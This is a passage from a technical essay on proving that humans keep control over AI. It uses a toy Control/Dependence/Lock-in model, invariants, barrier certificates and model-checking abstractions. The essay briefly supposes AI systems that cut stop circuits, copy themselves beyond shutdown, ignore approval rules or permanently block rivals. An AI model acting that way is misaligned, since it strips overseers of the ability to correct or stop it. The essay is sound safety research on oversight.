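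To compute the kernel of a finite model, software starts with all acceptable states and removes those from which every action leads out of the set. It repeats this until no more states can be removed. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which a controller can keep the system acceptable for at least k more steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory to harvesting, describes these sets as upper approximations of the kernel. A check over k steps likewise accepts every state from which control can last indefinitely, and possibly some from which it cannot.

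Suppose that humans in Control can either delegate, with the odds in the original table, or hold back, which keeps the world in Control for certain. In Dependence, none of their actions can rule out Lock-in. If an action must work under every possible random outcome, which is stricter than the basic definition, the first round removes Dependence and the second changes nothing, so the kernel is Control alone. Dependence is excluded even though ten out of eleven spells in it end well.

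The kernel depends on whether humans or the AI systems choose the action, as does recovery from Dependence. If humans choose it, the kernel is the set of states that satisfy ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ G ¬lock-in, meaning that humans have a strategy that keeps lock-in from ever occurring.

The existence of an action also doesn't mean that anyone will take it, so a proof that humans can keep control needs a further argument that they will. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) distinguishes states that need constant management from a "shelter", where a system can stay forever without effort. Human control in this example needs constant management, because humans have to decline to delegate every month, under the competitive pressure that makes gradual disempowerment plausible.

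Calculated kernels can also be wrong. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025), standard methods that divide a continuous state space into a grid may classify unsafe states as safe. The paper's method can err only by classifying safe states as unsafe, at any grid resolution.

### Ending a finite plan in a safe set

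Controlled invariant sets can extend a finite plan's guarantee beyond the end of the plan. In model predictive control, a common engineering method, the controller plans N actions ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again. A plan can be acceptable for all N steps and still end in a state where failure is unavoidable. For example, a five-second plan for a car might include no collision but end with the car at full speed just in front of a wall.

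Engineers prevent this by requiring that the plan end in a controlled invariant set S, called the terminal set. If today's plan ends in S, tomorrow's plan can consist of the remaining N − 1 actions plus one that keeps the system in S, which exists by the definition of S. So an acceptable plan exists tomorrow and, by the same argument, on every later day. The controller can choose a better plan, but it always has an acceptable one, provided that the model's predictions are correct or the plan allows for every disturbance.

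To deal directly with harm that begins after step T, the specification would require the run to end in a terminal set of states from which humans can keep control for good. This is a much stronger condition than avoiding Lock-in until step T, and it can be very restrictive. In the original example, a plan to delegate for twelve months doesn't qualify, because 13% of such runs end outside Control. Even one month of delegation has a 2% chance of ending in Dependence, so the only acceptable plan is never to delegate. If a mechanism blocks the transition to Lock-in, the terminal set can include Dependence, and every plan qualifies.

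The same idea underlies a design that Dalrymple cites in his thesis for ARIA. He wanted to train AI systems with "finite-horizon safety guarantees" and to have a backup policy ready for when verification of the main policy failed. Engineers call the traditional version a simplex architecture. It combines a powerful but unverified controller, a verified backup and a switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. But verifying a backup for complicated situations can be very hard.

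*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified backup controller. A decision module stores one plan that it has shown to be *permanently safe*, meaning that if the system carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever, every state remains acceptable under every possible disturbance. When the main controller proposes a command, the backup controller builds a plan that begins with it. If the module can show that this plan is permanently safe, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If it can't, or if the check takes too long, it continues with the old plan, so the system can still recover after any command it carries out.

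Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a permanently safe plan and the module never accepts a plan that isn't. They do this by proving the invariant that, at every step, the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. In one case study, neural networks steering a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision. With the decision module, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart. A module that rejected every new plan would also keep the system safe, so they also prove that a good enough module never interferes with a main controller that proposes only recoverable commands.

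This guarantee has no time limit, which is more than Dalrymple asked for, but it needs an accurate model and a safe state to end in. A car can pull over, and a swarm of aircraft can fly in separate circles until humans intervene. For an AI system embedded in society, the obvious last command is to switch it off, but that is permanently safe only if people can manage without it. A hospital can safely switch off its AI system while it still employs staff who can do the work. Once they have left, no safe plan can end by switching the system off, even if the switch still works. Applied to delegation, the design would let people hand over a task only while someone could still take it back.

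### Proving that humans keep deciding

The repaired example excludes Lock-in, but a run can still stay in Dependence forever without leaving the invariant. Proving GF decide, the requirement that humans decide again and again, therefore requires an argument about progress.

A ranking function r supplies one by assigning a whole number, zero or greater, to every state. For each state s in J where humans are not deciding, and each possible next state s′, the developer proves that

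$$\mathit{decide}(s')\;\lor\; r(s')<r(s)$$

A whole number cannot keep falling without going below zero, so humans must eventually decide. The number may rise again when they do. Noetherian induction, a proof method on Dalrymple's list of certificates, relies on the same fact.

The repaired example has no ranking function, because Dependence can follow Dependence, and the number would have to fall at that step even though the state is the same. Suppose a rule ends every delegation after six months. The model then needs a separate Dependence state for each number of months remaining, and that number is the ranking function. The world returns to Control within six months of entering Dependence, so GF decide holds on every run.

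In a finite model, a ranking function always gives a deadline of this kind. In a model with infinitely many states, it can also prove that something eventually happens even when no single deadline holds for every state, as when each appeal takes as long as the queue in front of it.

The value of this guarantee depends on what counts as a decision. If an official can renew a delegation under the six-month rule just by signing, and *decide* is true whenever someone signs, then GF *decide* holds even if nobody ever reads the papers.

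### Candidate invariants for human control

The easiest candidate to write down is that, at every step, an authorised person can stop the AI system within a minute. To prove consecution, the developer must show that the system cannot cut the stop circuit, change the list of authorised people, or copy itself to hardware that the circuit does not control. These are mostly engineering questions. The candidate falls short on the third obligation, because stopping one system doesn't stop competing systems, and people who depend on a system may be unable to do without it.

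Another candidate invariant requires human approval for every transfer of authority. Software can enforce this at the point of transfer. But humans could approve many small transfers until they have no authority left, or approve a transfer of the power to approve. To exclude these cases, the invariant must also require that humans can revoke every transfer and that nobody can delegate the power to approve or revoke.

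A floor on human capacity comes closer to what matters. Suppose a power grid needs at least 100 people who can run it without AI, and each year 10% of them retire or lose the skill. If the operator trains at least ten new people a year, the floor is an invariant, because n people this year become at least 0.9n + 10 next year, which is at least 100 whenever n is. If the operator trains only eight a year, consecution fails, since 100 people this year become 98 next year. A simulation that starts with 150 people would still pass a ten-year check, with 104 left, but the number would drop below the floor in year 12.

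None of the three candidates is likely to be inductive alone. The stop mechanism keeps working only if there are people who can maintain it. Those people keep their jobs only if nobody can transfer the work without approval. The approval rule holds only if someone can stop a system that ignores it. Bradley gives a small program with this structure, in which x and y each grow by the other's value. Neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" is inductive alone, but the two together are. A developer may therefore have to prove all three conditions together, and if one fails in practice, the argument for the other two also fails.

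### Can the right survive without the ability?

The main objection to such invariants is that a formal right can persist while the ability to use it decays. A law might still guarantee people the power to switch off an AI system a century after the last person who understood it retired. The off switch would work, every transfer would be signed, and every obligation in the proof would still hold, but humans could no longer direct or correct the system.

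The objection is correct about the stop mechanism and the approval rule. Putting the ability itself into the invariant, as the floor on capacity does, would answer it, but only if someone can measure that ability. Counting certificates or job titles would repeat the problem, because those can outlast the skill. Unannounced drills would be better evidence. An operator could run part of the grid by hand for a day, with the AI systems disconnected, and count the people who managed it.

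Measuring capacity does not prove that it will last. Consecution also requires a limit on how fast capacity can fall, and skills take time to rebuild. If training takes three years and the grid loses 10% of its qualified people each year, an operator that has stopped training people must restart while at least 138 remain, or the number will fall below 100 before the first trainees finish. Mehmood and colleagues make the same point about physical systems. Because these systems have inertia, checking only that the next state is safe may leave too little time to correct course. The rule that triggers new training must also work if people lose interest, for instance by automatically ending delegations when a drill falls short.

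A drill can test whether people can operate a grid by hand, but it is much harder to test whether a minister who has followed an AI system's advice for twenty years could tell when to overrule it. A developer who cannot measure an ability like this should leave it out of the invariant and state it as an assumption.

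## Bounding the probability of ever losing control

In the three-state example, a power cut-off that fails one time in a hundred raises the average time to Lock-in from 54 years to about 5,000. But the probability that Lock-in happens eventually is still 1.

### Why a persistent risk becomes a certainty

Suppose that each month, if control has not yet been irreversibly lost, the chance of irreversibly losing it that month is at least some fixed δ > 0. Then the probability of getting through n months without such a loss is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small δ is.

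The risk does not have to be present every month. In the three-state example, a world in Control cannot reach Lock-in in one month, but from either Control or Dependence, the chance of reaching it within two months is at least 0.0002. The probability of avoiding Lock-in for n two-month periods is therefore at most 0.9998ⁿ.

Even if humans are certain to lose control eventually, the loss can be too remote to matter. At a constant risk of one in a million a year, the chance of having lost control reaches 50% after about 693,000 years, and is only 0.02% over two centuries. That risk could be acceptable in a specification covering two centuries, but it is incompatible with a claim that humans will *always* be able to regain control.

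The argument needs the minimum δ to hold after every possible history, and there are several ways in which it might not. The risk can fade. If hₜ is the chance of a loss in month t, given that none has happened before, the probability of never having one is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t)$$

This is above zero exactly when every hₜ is below 1 and their sum is finite. Even a risk that falls towards zero may therefore not be enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum is infinite and eventual loss of control is certain, although it takes about 10³⁰ years to become as likely as not.

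The world can also reach a state from which a loss is impossible, or the developer may not know whether there is a risk. Suppose the monthly chance of a loss is constant and equally likely to be 0.2% or zero. The developer's estimate for the first month is 0.1%, but the probability of an eventual loss is 50%. Each month without a loss is evidence for zero, so the estimate falls over time. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% a month is therefore committed to expecting an eventual loss only if they would give much the same figure after a thousand years without one.

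### The supermartingale bound

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above its current value. The money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games is an example. In 1939 Jean Ville proved that if such a quantity Vₜ is never negative, then for any λ > 0

$$P\Big(\sup_{t\ge 0}V_t\ge\lambda\Big)\le\frac{E[V_0]}{\lambda}$$

A gambler who starts with £1, cannot go into debt and plays only games that don't favour them has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching £10. Stopping cannot make the games favourable, so the expected amount at any later time is still at most £1. If the chance of reaching £10 were above one in ten, the expected amount would eventually be more than £1.

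To apply this to loss of control, a developer assigns a value V(s) to every state s and proves three things:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(s)&\ge 0 &&\text{in every state}\\
V(s)&\ge 1 &&\text{in every lost state}\\
E[V(s')\mid s]&\le V(s) &&\text{in every other state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here s′ is the next state. If we stop each run when it reaches a lost state, the value along the run is a supermartingale that never goes below zero. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives

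$$P(\text{ever lost}\mid s_0)\le V(s_0)$$

Control engineers call such a function a stochastic barrier certificate. Like an invariant, it covers all future time, although proving it requires checking only single steps. An invariant is the special case in which the function is 0 inside the set and 1 outside it.

No certificate can give a bound below 1 in the three-state example. Let u be the value of Control and v the value of Dependence, and give Lock-in the lowest value allowed, which is 1. The third condition requires

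$$
\begin{aligned}
0.98u+0.02v&\le u\\
0.10u+0.89v+0.01&\le v
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line simplifies to v ≤ u. The second gives 0.10u + 0.01 ≤ 0.11v ≤ 0.11u, so u must be at least 1. No valid bound can be lower, because the true probability is 1.

A certificate exists whenever the model's true probability of ever losing control is below 1. The developer can set V(s) to the probability of ever reaching a lost state from s, which satisfies all three conditions. In a large model, it is hard to find that function or one close to it.

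### Letting the expected value rise

Robots often have the same problem as the three-state example. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, consider robots that are stable only near a desired position and are subject to Gaussian noise. Because this noise has no maximum size, a large enough disturbance will eventually make the robot fail. They point out that no supermartingale exists unless the noise dies away near the stable point. As far as they know, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas gave the first algorithm for finding supermartingale certificates, but it works only if the system is stable when it starts close enough to the desired position.

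Harold Kushner had already found a way around this in the 1960s. His version lets the expected value rise by up to c at each step, in return for a time limit:

$$P(\text{lost within }T\text{ steps}\mid s_0)\le V(s_0)+cT$$

The proof again stops each run when it reaches a lost state. After T steps, the expected value of V is at most V(s₀) + cT. Since V is at least 1 in lost states and never negative, the probability of having reached a lost state is at most this expected value.

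For the three-state example, let the values of Control, Dependence and Lock-in be 0, 1/13 and 1. From Control, the expected value next month is 0.02 × 1/13, a rise of 0.02/13. From Dependence, it is 0.89/13 + 0.01 = 1.02/13, also a rise of 0.02/13. So c is 0.02/13, or about 0.0015 a month, and the bound at month 12 is 12 × 0.02/13, or 1.8%. The true probability is 0.88%, so the system meets the 1% limit but would fail a check that relied on this certificate.

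Almost all of the difference comes from the 12% of runs that are in Dependence at month 12, because the certificate counts each of them as a thirteenth of a Lock-in. A different fixed value for Dependence would loosen the bound, because a lower value increases the expected rise from Dependence and a higher one increases the expected rise from Control.

The bound reaches 100% at month 650, when the true probability is about 63%, and is uninformative from then on. Steinhardt and Tedrake acknowledge that a linear bound has the wrong shape, and that Kushner also derived one in which the probability of success decays exponentially. A similar argument works here. If Control has a value of 1, Dependence 0.922 and Lock-in 0, then from either of the first two states, the expected value next month is at least 0.99844 times the current one, so after T months it is at least 0.99844ᵀ. Since no state is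 worth more than 1, the probability of having avoided Lock-in is at least that high. By year 50, this limits the probability of Lock-in to 61%. The true probability is 60%, and the linear bound is 92%.

Certificates for physical systems can be much looser, so a weak bound is poor evidence that a system is dangerous. Steinhardt and Tedrake proved that a simulated pendulum, balanced upright for an hour, had less than a one in 1,000 chance of tipping too far if it started near upright. They estimated the true chance at about one in ten billion. They also studied a spoked wheel rolling down uneven ground, a simple model of walking. One certificate guaranteed an even chance that the wheel would still be rolling after 50 impacts, and a better one, which used a simplified model of the noise, raised that to about 12,600 impacts. An earlier calculation had put the average time to failure at 643,600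 impacts.

### Adding a permanently safe state

Suppose we add a fourth state, Safe, to the three-state example, and the world can never leave it. Each month, a world in Control has a 0.02 chance of reaching Safe, so its chance of staying in Control falls from 0.98 to 0.96. The probability of ever reaching Lock-in is now 1/12, or 8.3%.

The certificate gives Control 1/12, Dependence 1/6, Lock-in 1 and Safe 0. Two lines of arithmetic verify it:

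$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Control:}\quad & 0.96\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}+0.02\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}+0.02\cdot 0=\tfrac{1}{12}\\
\text{Dependence:}\quad & 0.10\cdot\tfrac{1}{12}+0.89\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}+0.01\cdot 1=\tfrac{1}{6}
\end{aligned}
$$

A twelve-month check would show little effect from the change. The probability of Lock-in by month 12 is 0.82% with the Safe state and 0.88% without it, although the probabilities of eventual Lock-in are 8.3% and 100%.

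If s is the monthly chance of moving from Control to Safe, the eventual probability of Lock-in is 0.02/(0.02 + 11s). Keeping that probability below 1% would require s to be above 0.18. In his first thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple wrote of "ending the acute risk period" and hoped to do so within fifteen years. If moving from Control to Safe took fifteen years on average, s would be 1/180 and the probability of Lock-in would be about 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on how quickly the world can reach Safe, as well as on whether it can.

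One certificate can also cover a range of human behaviour. Suppose, as before, that the monthly chance of slipping into Dependence is between 0.01 and 0.04 and the chance of recovering is between 0.05 and 0.20. Suppose also that the chance of reaching Safe is at least 0.01. Values of 0.4 for Control and 0.5 for Dependence then satisfy the conditions for every combination of these chances, even if people's behaviour changes from month to month. The eventual risk of Lock-in is therefore at most 40%. This bound is high, but it holds for all time and doesn't require predicting exactly what people will do.

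### Who may choose permanent safety?

Safe is irreversible too, which makes it a form of lock-in. It counts as a success in the certificate only because the modeller gave it the value 0. The arithmetic is the same whether Safe stands for an international agreement that most people support or for one company's AI system preventing anyone else from ever building another.

A specification can separate these cases by counting a move to Safe as a success only if people chose it through an accepted process. Suppose a single company or government imposes half of the moves to Safe, and the specification counts those moves as lock-in. The probability of a forbidden outcome then rises from 1/12 to 13/24, or about 54%. The definition of a legitimate choice matters far more here than the 0.01 chance of moving from Dependence to Lock-in.

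Specifications contain choices about acceptable risk. In the second ARIA thesis, Ammann asks how those choices can be well informed and legitimate for the people they affect. She is interested in processes that let diverse groups deliberate over them, and in formal bargaining methods for combining the groups' preferences. Such processes suit choices that people can revisit. A permanent choice also binds people not yet born, who cannot take part in the bargaining or reopen it.

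Making as little as possible permanent would help. Safe could be a large set of states in which people can change their laws, values and use of AI, with only the barrier against Lock-in fixed. I think this is the most defensible version, but someone still has to decide where the barrier goes, and a mistake there would be permanent.

The alternative is to leave some risk. Dalrymple's thesis refers to reducing the risk from rogue AI systems to an acceptable level, which need not be zero. If the world had a one-in-a-million chance each month of moving from Safe to Lock-in, eventual Lock-in would again be certain, but the average wait after reaching Safe would be more than 80,000 years. Many people might prefer that to a permanent decision made now.

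### A risk that fades

Nothing has to become permanently safe if the risk itself keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the chance of an irreversible loss is 0.001 in the first month and shrinks by 1% each month. The total over all time is

$$0.001\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\cdots)=\frac{0.001}{1-0.99}=0.1$$

The probability of ever having a loss is therefore at most 10%. The exact figure is about 9.5%, and the sum is slightly higher because it ignores that an irreversible loss can happen only once. This argument also has a certificate that depends on the date. In month t, counting from zero, a world that has not had a loss has the value 0.1 × 0.99ᵗ.

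How useful the bound is depends on how fast the risk declines. If the risk shrank by only 0.1% a month, the monthly risks would add up to 1 and the bound would be useless, although the true probability would be about 63%. In the three-state example, either the chance of entering Dependence or the chance of moving on to Lock-in would have to decline in this way.

It is hard to see what evidence could establish that a risk will keep falling for ever. Suppose the monthly risk of losing control starts at one in 1,000 and shrinks by 1% a month until it levels off at one in 100,000. It would take about 38 years to level off, and until then the record would look exactly like one in which the risk keeps falling for good. The eventual probability of loss is under 10% if the risk keeps falling, but 100% if it levels off. Besides the trend, a developer needs a reason to expect the decline to continue,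 such as defences that improve faster than the AI systems they guard against.

### Certificates for neural controllers

When a neural network controls a system, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, used this approach to verify that a system settles into a stable condition with probability 1. But its certificates did not address whether the system does something dangerous before it settles.

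*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate proving that a system has at least probability p of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe region. The certificate assigns each state a nonnegative value, which is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region. Until the system reaches the target, the value must fall by some minimum amount in expectation at each step. For p = 0.9, the value would have to rise at least tenfold for the system to enter the unsafe region, and by Ville's inequality the chance of this is at most one in ten.

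A learner trains the controller and the certificate together. A verifier then divides the space of possible states into a grid and checks a slightly stricter condition at the grid points, with enough margin to guarantee that the original condition holds between them. If the check fails, the learner trains again on the counterexample. On three simulated tasks, Žikelić and colleagues obtained guarantees of 90.4% to 93.3%. When they adapted the earlier method to the same tasks, its guarantee was only 47.9% for an inverted pendulum, and it failed on collision avoidance. Their own method repaired only two of three poorly trained controllers by continuing to train them alongside the certificate.

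*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) builds the check into the training. For each cell of the grid, the program computes the worst possible violation of the certificate's conditions, and training pushes the total toward zero. If the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. A 2025 method by Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina ran out of memory on a three-dimensional test system, while the new method worked on a five-dimensional one.

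The table compares these results with the earlier pendulum certificate, which a program found by optimisation, without a neural network. "Dimensions" is the number of continuous quantities that describe the system's state.

| Work | System | Dimensions | Guaranteed success | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and Tedrake | Pendulum | 2 | Over 99.9% near upright | 360,000 steps (one hour) |
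| Žikelić and colleagues | Inverted pendulum, controller also trained | 2 | 92.1% | Unlimited |
| Kong and colleagues | Tilt-rotor aircraft, controller also trained | 3 | 95% | Unlimited |
| Kong and colleagues | Random growth process | 5 | 95% | Unlimited |
| Kong and colleagues | Random growth process, sampled | 10 | 99.9994%, on a condition | Unlimited |

The condition in the last row is needed because Kong and colleagues, to reach ten dimensions, tested a million randomly chosen states instead of checking every cell. They can be almost certain that the certificate's requirements hold everywhere except possibly in a region containing at most 0.013% of the states, as weighted by the sampling. The 99.9994% follows only if the requirements hold in that region too. Even if the region is small, the system could visit it often, since a controller could steer straight into it.

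The horizon is "unlimited" in that these certificates set no deadline for reaching the target, but they don't cover what happens afterwards. In the original three-state example, a world in Dependence returns to Control before reaching Lock-in with probability 10/11. A developer who chose Control as the target could therefore certify a success rate of close to 91% over an unlimited horizon, even though the world is certain to end in Lock-in. The guarantee supports a claim about permanent control only if the target is itself permanently safe.

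A requirement such as GF *decide*, that humans decide again and again, has no final target. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, reports recent progress on certificates for such broader requirements but says that much more work is needed on both these certificates and scaling up.

### From aircraft to institutions

In the tests by Kong and colleagues, adding a fifth dimension multiplied the running time by 27, from about 70 minutes to 32 hours. If each further dimension did the same, eight dimensions would take about 70 years, though this is a crude extrapolation. Faster computers and better methods will make more dimensions feasible, but the number of grid cells can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

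Even a very simple model of institutions would have more dimensions than these test systems. Suppose a modeller divides society into ten sectors, such as energy, finance and defence, and describes each by two numbers: the share of decisions that AI systems make, and the number of people who could take over from them. This model has twenty dimensions, twice as many as the sampled test and four times as many as the largest full test, yet it leaves out elections, military rivalry and what people believe about AI. The test systems also came with equations for their motion and noise, which nobody has for a society.

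Ammann does not propose certificates of this kind for societies. She places macroeconomic modelling among the scientific applications of ARIA's tools, where the goal is more transparent models and "not certified autonomy". She suggests that such models may need to be verified for consistency instead of correctness.

The limit on dimensions applies to continuous models, and a coarser model can avoid it. If each of the twenty numbers becomes a yes-or-no variable, such as whether enough people could still run the power grid, the model has about a million states. Finding a certificate then requires solving a large set of linear inequalities, which ordinary software can do. The developer's main obstacle is then justifying the claim that the twenty yes-or-no answers preserve everything that could lead to Lock-in.

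## Checking a simplified model instead

A model of society with twenty yes-or-no variables is small enough to check completely. The result supports a claim about a more detailed model only if the two models are related in a way that suits the property being checked. A simplification that is safe for showing that something never happens can wrongly show that humans can recover.

### What makes a simplification sound

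An abstraction is sound if it includes every behaviour of the detailed model. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition in a footnote. Let f be the rule for a step in the detailed model, g the rule for a step in the simplified one, and a the relation that links each detailed state to the simplified states that stand for it. With ";" read as "and then", the condition is

$$f\,;\,a\;\preceq\;a\,;\,g$$

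Any possible result of taking a step in the detailed model and then simplifying must also be a possible result of simplifying first and then taking a step in the simplified model.

In the footnote, g returns a single probability distribution for each simplified state, which often can't represent all the states merged into it. If one simplified state stands for both Control and Dependence, the chance of Lock-in next month is 0 or 0.01, depending on which of the two the world is actually in, and no single distribution can give both values. The world models in the paper's appendix solve this problem by returning sets of distributions.

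Without probabilities, the condition becomes a *simulation relation*. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, use a relation H that pairs detailed states s with simplified states s′. Paired states must agree on every fact the specification mentions, and

$$H(s,s')\wedge T(s,s_1)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists s_1':\;T'(s',s_1')\wedge H(s_1,s_1')$$

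Here T and T′ are the possible steps of the two models. The simplified model can match any step the detailed model takes. If every initial state of the detailed model also has a partner among the simplified model's initial states, then every run of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simplified model.

The usual way to obtain such a relation is to sort the detailed states into groups and treat each group as one state. A group can lead to another if at least one of its members can lead to a member of the other. Each fact in the specification must be either true in all members of a group or false in all of them. Control and Dependence can therefore share a group in a check for Lock-in, but not in a check that mentions *control*, which is true in only one of them.

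### Refining the model with counterexamples

A group of merged states can make any transition that one of its members can make, so the simplified model often allows behaviour that the real system does not. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that goes from green to yellow to red. If a modeller merges green and yellow into "go", then "go" can lead to red or back to itself. The simplified light can therefore stay on "go" forever, which violates the requirement that the light turn red again and again. This counterexample is called *spurious* because the real light meets the requirement.

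The method uses spurious counterexamples to find where the model needs more detail. The program starts with a coarse model, which merges states that neither the specification nor the conditions in the design's code tell apart. If the property holds in the coarse model, it also holds in the detailed one, and the program stops. If the check finds a counterexample, the program tries to replay it on the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, the counterexample is a real error. If it fails, the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits the group of merged states where the replay got stuck so that the counterexample disappears, then checks again.

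Suppose the property is that Lock-in never happens, and the coarse model merges Control and Dependence into "Not locked in". The check finds a path directly from that group to Lock-in. Replaying this path in the full model fails because the world starts in Control and cannot reach Lock-in in one step. The program then splits the group, checks again and finds a real counterexample, the path from Control through Dependence to Lock-in. In the milder model, where neither state leads to Lock-in, the coarse version is enough to prove the property, so the program never has to distinguish Control from Dependence.

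Simplifying a large design can make an otherwise impossible check possible. Clarke and colleagues tried their tool on a Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables and 10,000 lines of code that two other model checkers had failed to verify. Their tool found a subtle error. It simplified 144 of the variables automatically and needed only three rounds of refinement.

Finding the best way to split a group is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the tool uses a reasonably good split instead. Simplifying each part of a system before combining them takes much less computation than combining them first, but it adds more false behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a car may drive only when the light is green. If a modeller simplifies the light and the car separately, the combined model contains a state in which the car drives through a red light, which doesn't happen if the modeller combines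 them before simplifying.

Replaying counterexamples is the hardest part of the method to apply to human control. A chip designer can replay a counterexample on the design itself, but nobody has a detailed model of a society, so a developer would have to ask experts whether the counterexample could really occur. If the experts dismiss a real counterexample as spurious, the next refinement removes a real danger from the model and makes the abstraction unsound.

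### Which properties carry over

*Abstraction and Abstraction Refinement*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Model Checking*, explains that different notions of abstraction preserve different kinds of temporal properties. Three of these notions matter for the formulas used here.

| Relation | What it requires | What carries over to the detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The simplified model can match every detailed step | Claims about every run, such as G ¬lost and GF decide |
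| Bisimulation | Each model can match every step of the other | Also AG EF control |
| Alternating simulation, for humans | The detailed model can match every choice that humans have in the simplified one, whatever the AI systems do | ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control |

Simulation preserves claims about every run because every run of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simplified one. For example, if no run of the simplified model reaches Lock-in, no run of the detailed model does either.

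AG EF control also requires certain runs to exist, and a simplified model may contain runs that the detailed one lacks. Suppose a modeller merges Dependence and Lock-in into a single state, Lost. The merge is sound, since *control* is false in both. Dependence can lead to Control, so Lost can too, even when it stands for Lock-in. The simplified model therefore satisfies AG EF control. The three-state example does not satisfy it, because nothing leads out of Lock-in.

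A failed check of AG EF control doesn't carry over either, because the simplified state with no way back may be reachable only through spurious runs.

Onderka (2024) points out in *Input-based Framework for Three-valued Abstraction Refinement* that refinement by counterexample cannot verify recovery properties. Because most abstraction tools use this method, he warns that designers may not check whether a system can always return to a known state, or even think of requiring it. His example is a device that stores the largest number it has received, which can never return to zero unless the designer adds a reset input.

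Keeping two kinds of transition fixes this. A *may*-transition is one that some state in the group might have, and a *must*-transition is one that the detailed model definitely has. A proof of recovery has to use must-transitions for the way back, while considering every state that may-transitions can reach. In the merged model, the step from Lost to Control is only a may-transition, so the check returns "unknown" instead of a false "yes". Splitting Lost into its two parts then gives the correct answer, "no".

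In earlier versions of this approach, splitting a state could destroy must-transitions and make a known answer unknown again. Onderka avoids this by splitting the system's inputs instead, since every real input is certainly possible, and he has released a free tool for this. His method suits a model in which a stop order is an input that can arrive at any time.

Bisimulation removes the problem, but it allows far fewer merges. Dependence and Lock-in can't be merged, because of the two, only Dependence can lead to Control. Control and Dependence can't be merged either, even in a check that mentions only Lock-in, because Dependence can lead directly to Lock-in and Control can't. In the three-state example, bisimulation allows no simplification.

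A claim about what humans can bring about needs alternating simulation, which Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, describe as a game between a critic and a defender of the simplification. In each round:

1. The critic picks a choice for the humans in the simplified model.
2. The defender picks a choice for them in the detailed model.
3. The critic decides what the AI systems do in the detailed model.
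4. The defender decides what they do in the simplified one, and the resulting states must match.

If the defender can always keep going, humans can achieve in the detailed model whatever they can achieve in the simplified one. For finite models, software can check in polynomial time whether the defender can always keep going.

A simplification may therefore leave out human options and give the AI systems extra ones, but it must not add human options or remove the AI systems' options. The full requirement, AG ⟨⟨humans⟩⟩ F control, also needs the same pairing of states to be an ordinary simulation, so that every reachable state in the detailed model is paired with a state in the simplified one.

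Comparing runs cannot replace this test. In one example from Alur and colleagues, two programs each control one of two switches. In a variant, the second program sets both switches whenever both are off. The original and the variant have exactly the same possible runs, but in the variant the second program has more power and the first has less. Two world models could likewise produce identical rollouts but differ in whether humans can force a return to control.

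### Two ways to merge Control and Dependence

The sound way to merge Control and Dependence, when the property concerns only Lock-in, is to let the monthly chance of Lock-in be anything from 0 to 0.01. The verifier has to assume the worst, so the bound at month 12 is

$$1-0.99^{12}=11.4\%$$

The true figure is 0.88%. The bound is correct but about thirteen times too high, so a system that meets the 1% limit fails the check. The bound is this high because the merged model allows the world to be in Dependence every month, including the first.

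The other way is to fit one constant rate to the first year. A monthly probability of about 0.00074 reproduces the 0.88% at month 12, so the fitted model looks far better than the sound one. But it compounds the first-year risk, which gives only about half the true figure at year 10.

The fitted model fails because it doesn't track whether a run is in Control or Dependence. The real monthly chance of Lock-in is zero in the first month and climbs to about 0.00156 as more of the surviving runs move into Dependence. A single rate would be right only if Lock-in were equally likely from Control and Dependence. More data from the first year would only confirm the fit, but data from the second year would show the error, because the risk nearly doubles during that year.

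The sound merge becomes much tighter if we add the fact that, among runs that have avoided Lock-in, the share in Dependence starts at zero and never exceeds 15.6%. This limit is an invariant, because if the share is at most 15.6% one month, the transition table implies that it is at most 15.6% the next. The average monthly chance of Lock-in among those runs is therefore at most 0.156 × 0.01 = 0.00156.

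| Time | True risk | Sound merge | Sound merge with the 15.6% cap | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0.88% | 11.4% | 1.9% | 0.88% |
| Year 10 | 16% | 70% | 17% | 8.5% |
| Year 50 | 60% | 99.8% | 61% | 36% |

The capped bound is still too high to meet the 1% limit at month 12, but it is almost exact over decades. However, proving the cap requires the 0.02 chance of slipping into Dependence and the 0.10 chance of recovering, which are the claims about human behaviour that the plain merge did not need.

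### When one step stands for many

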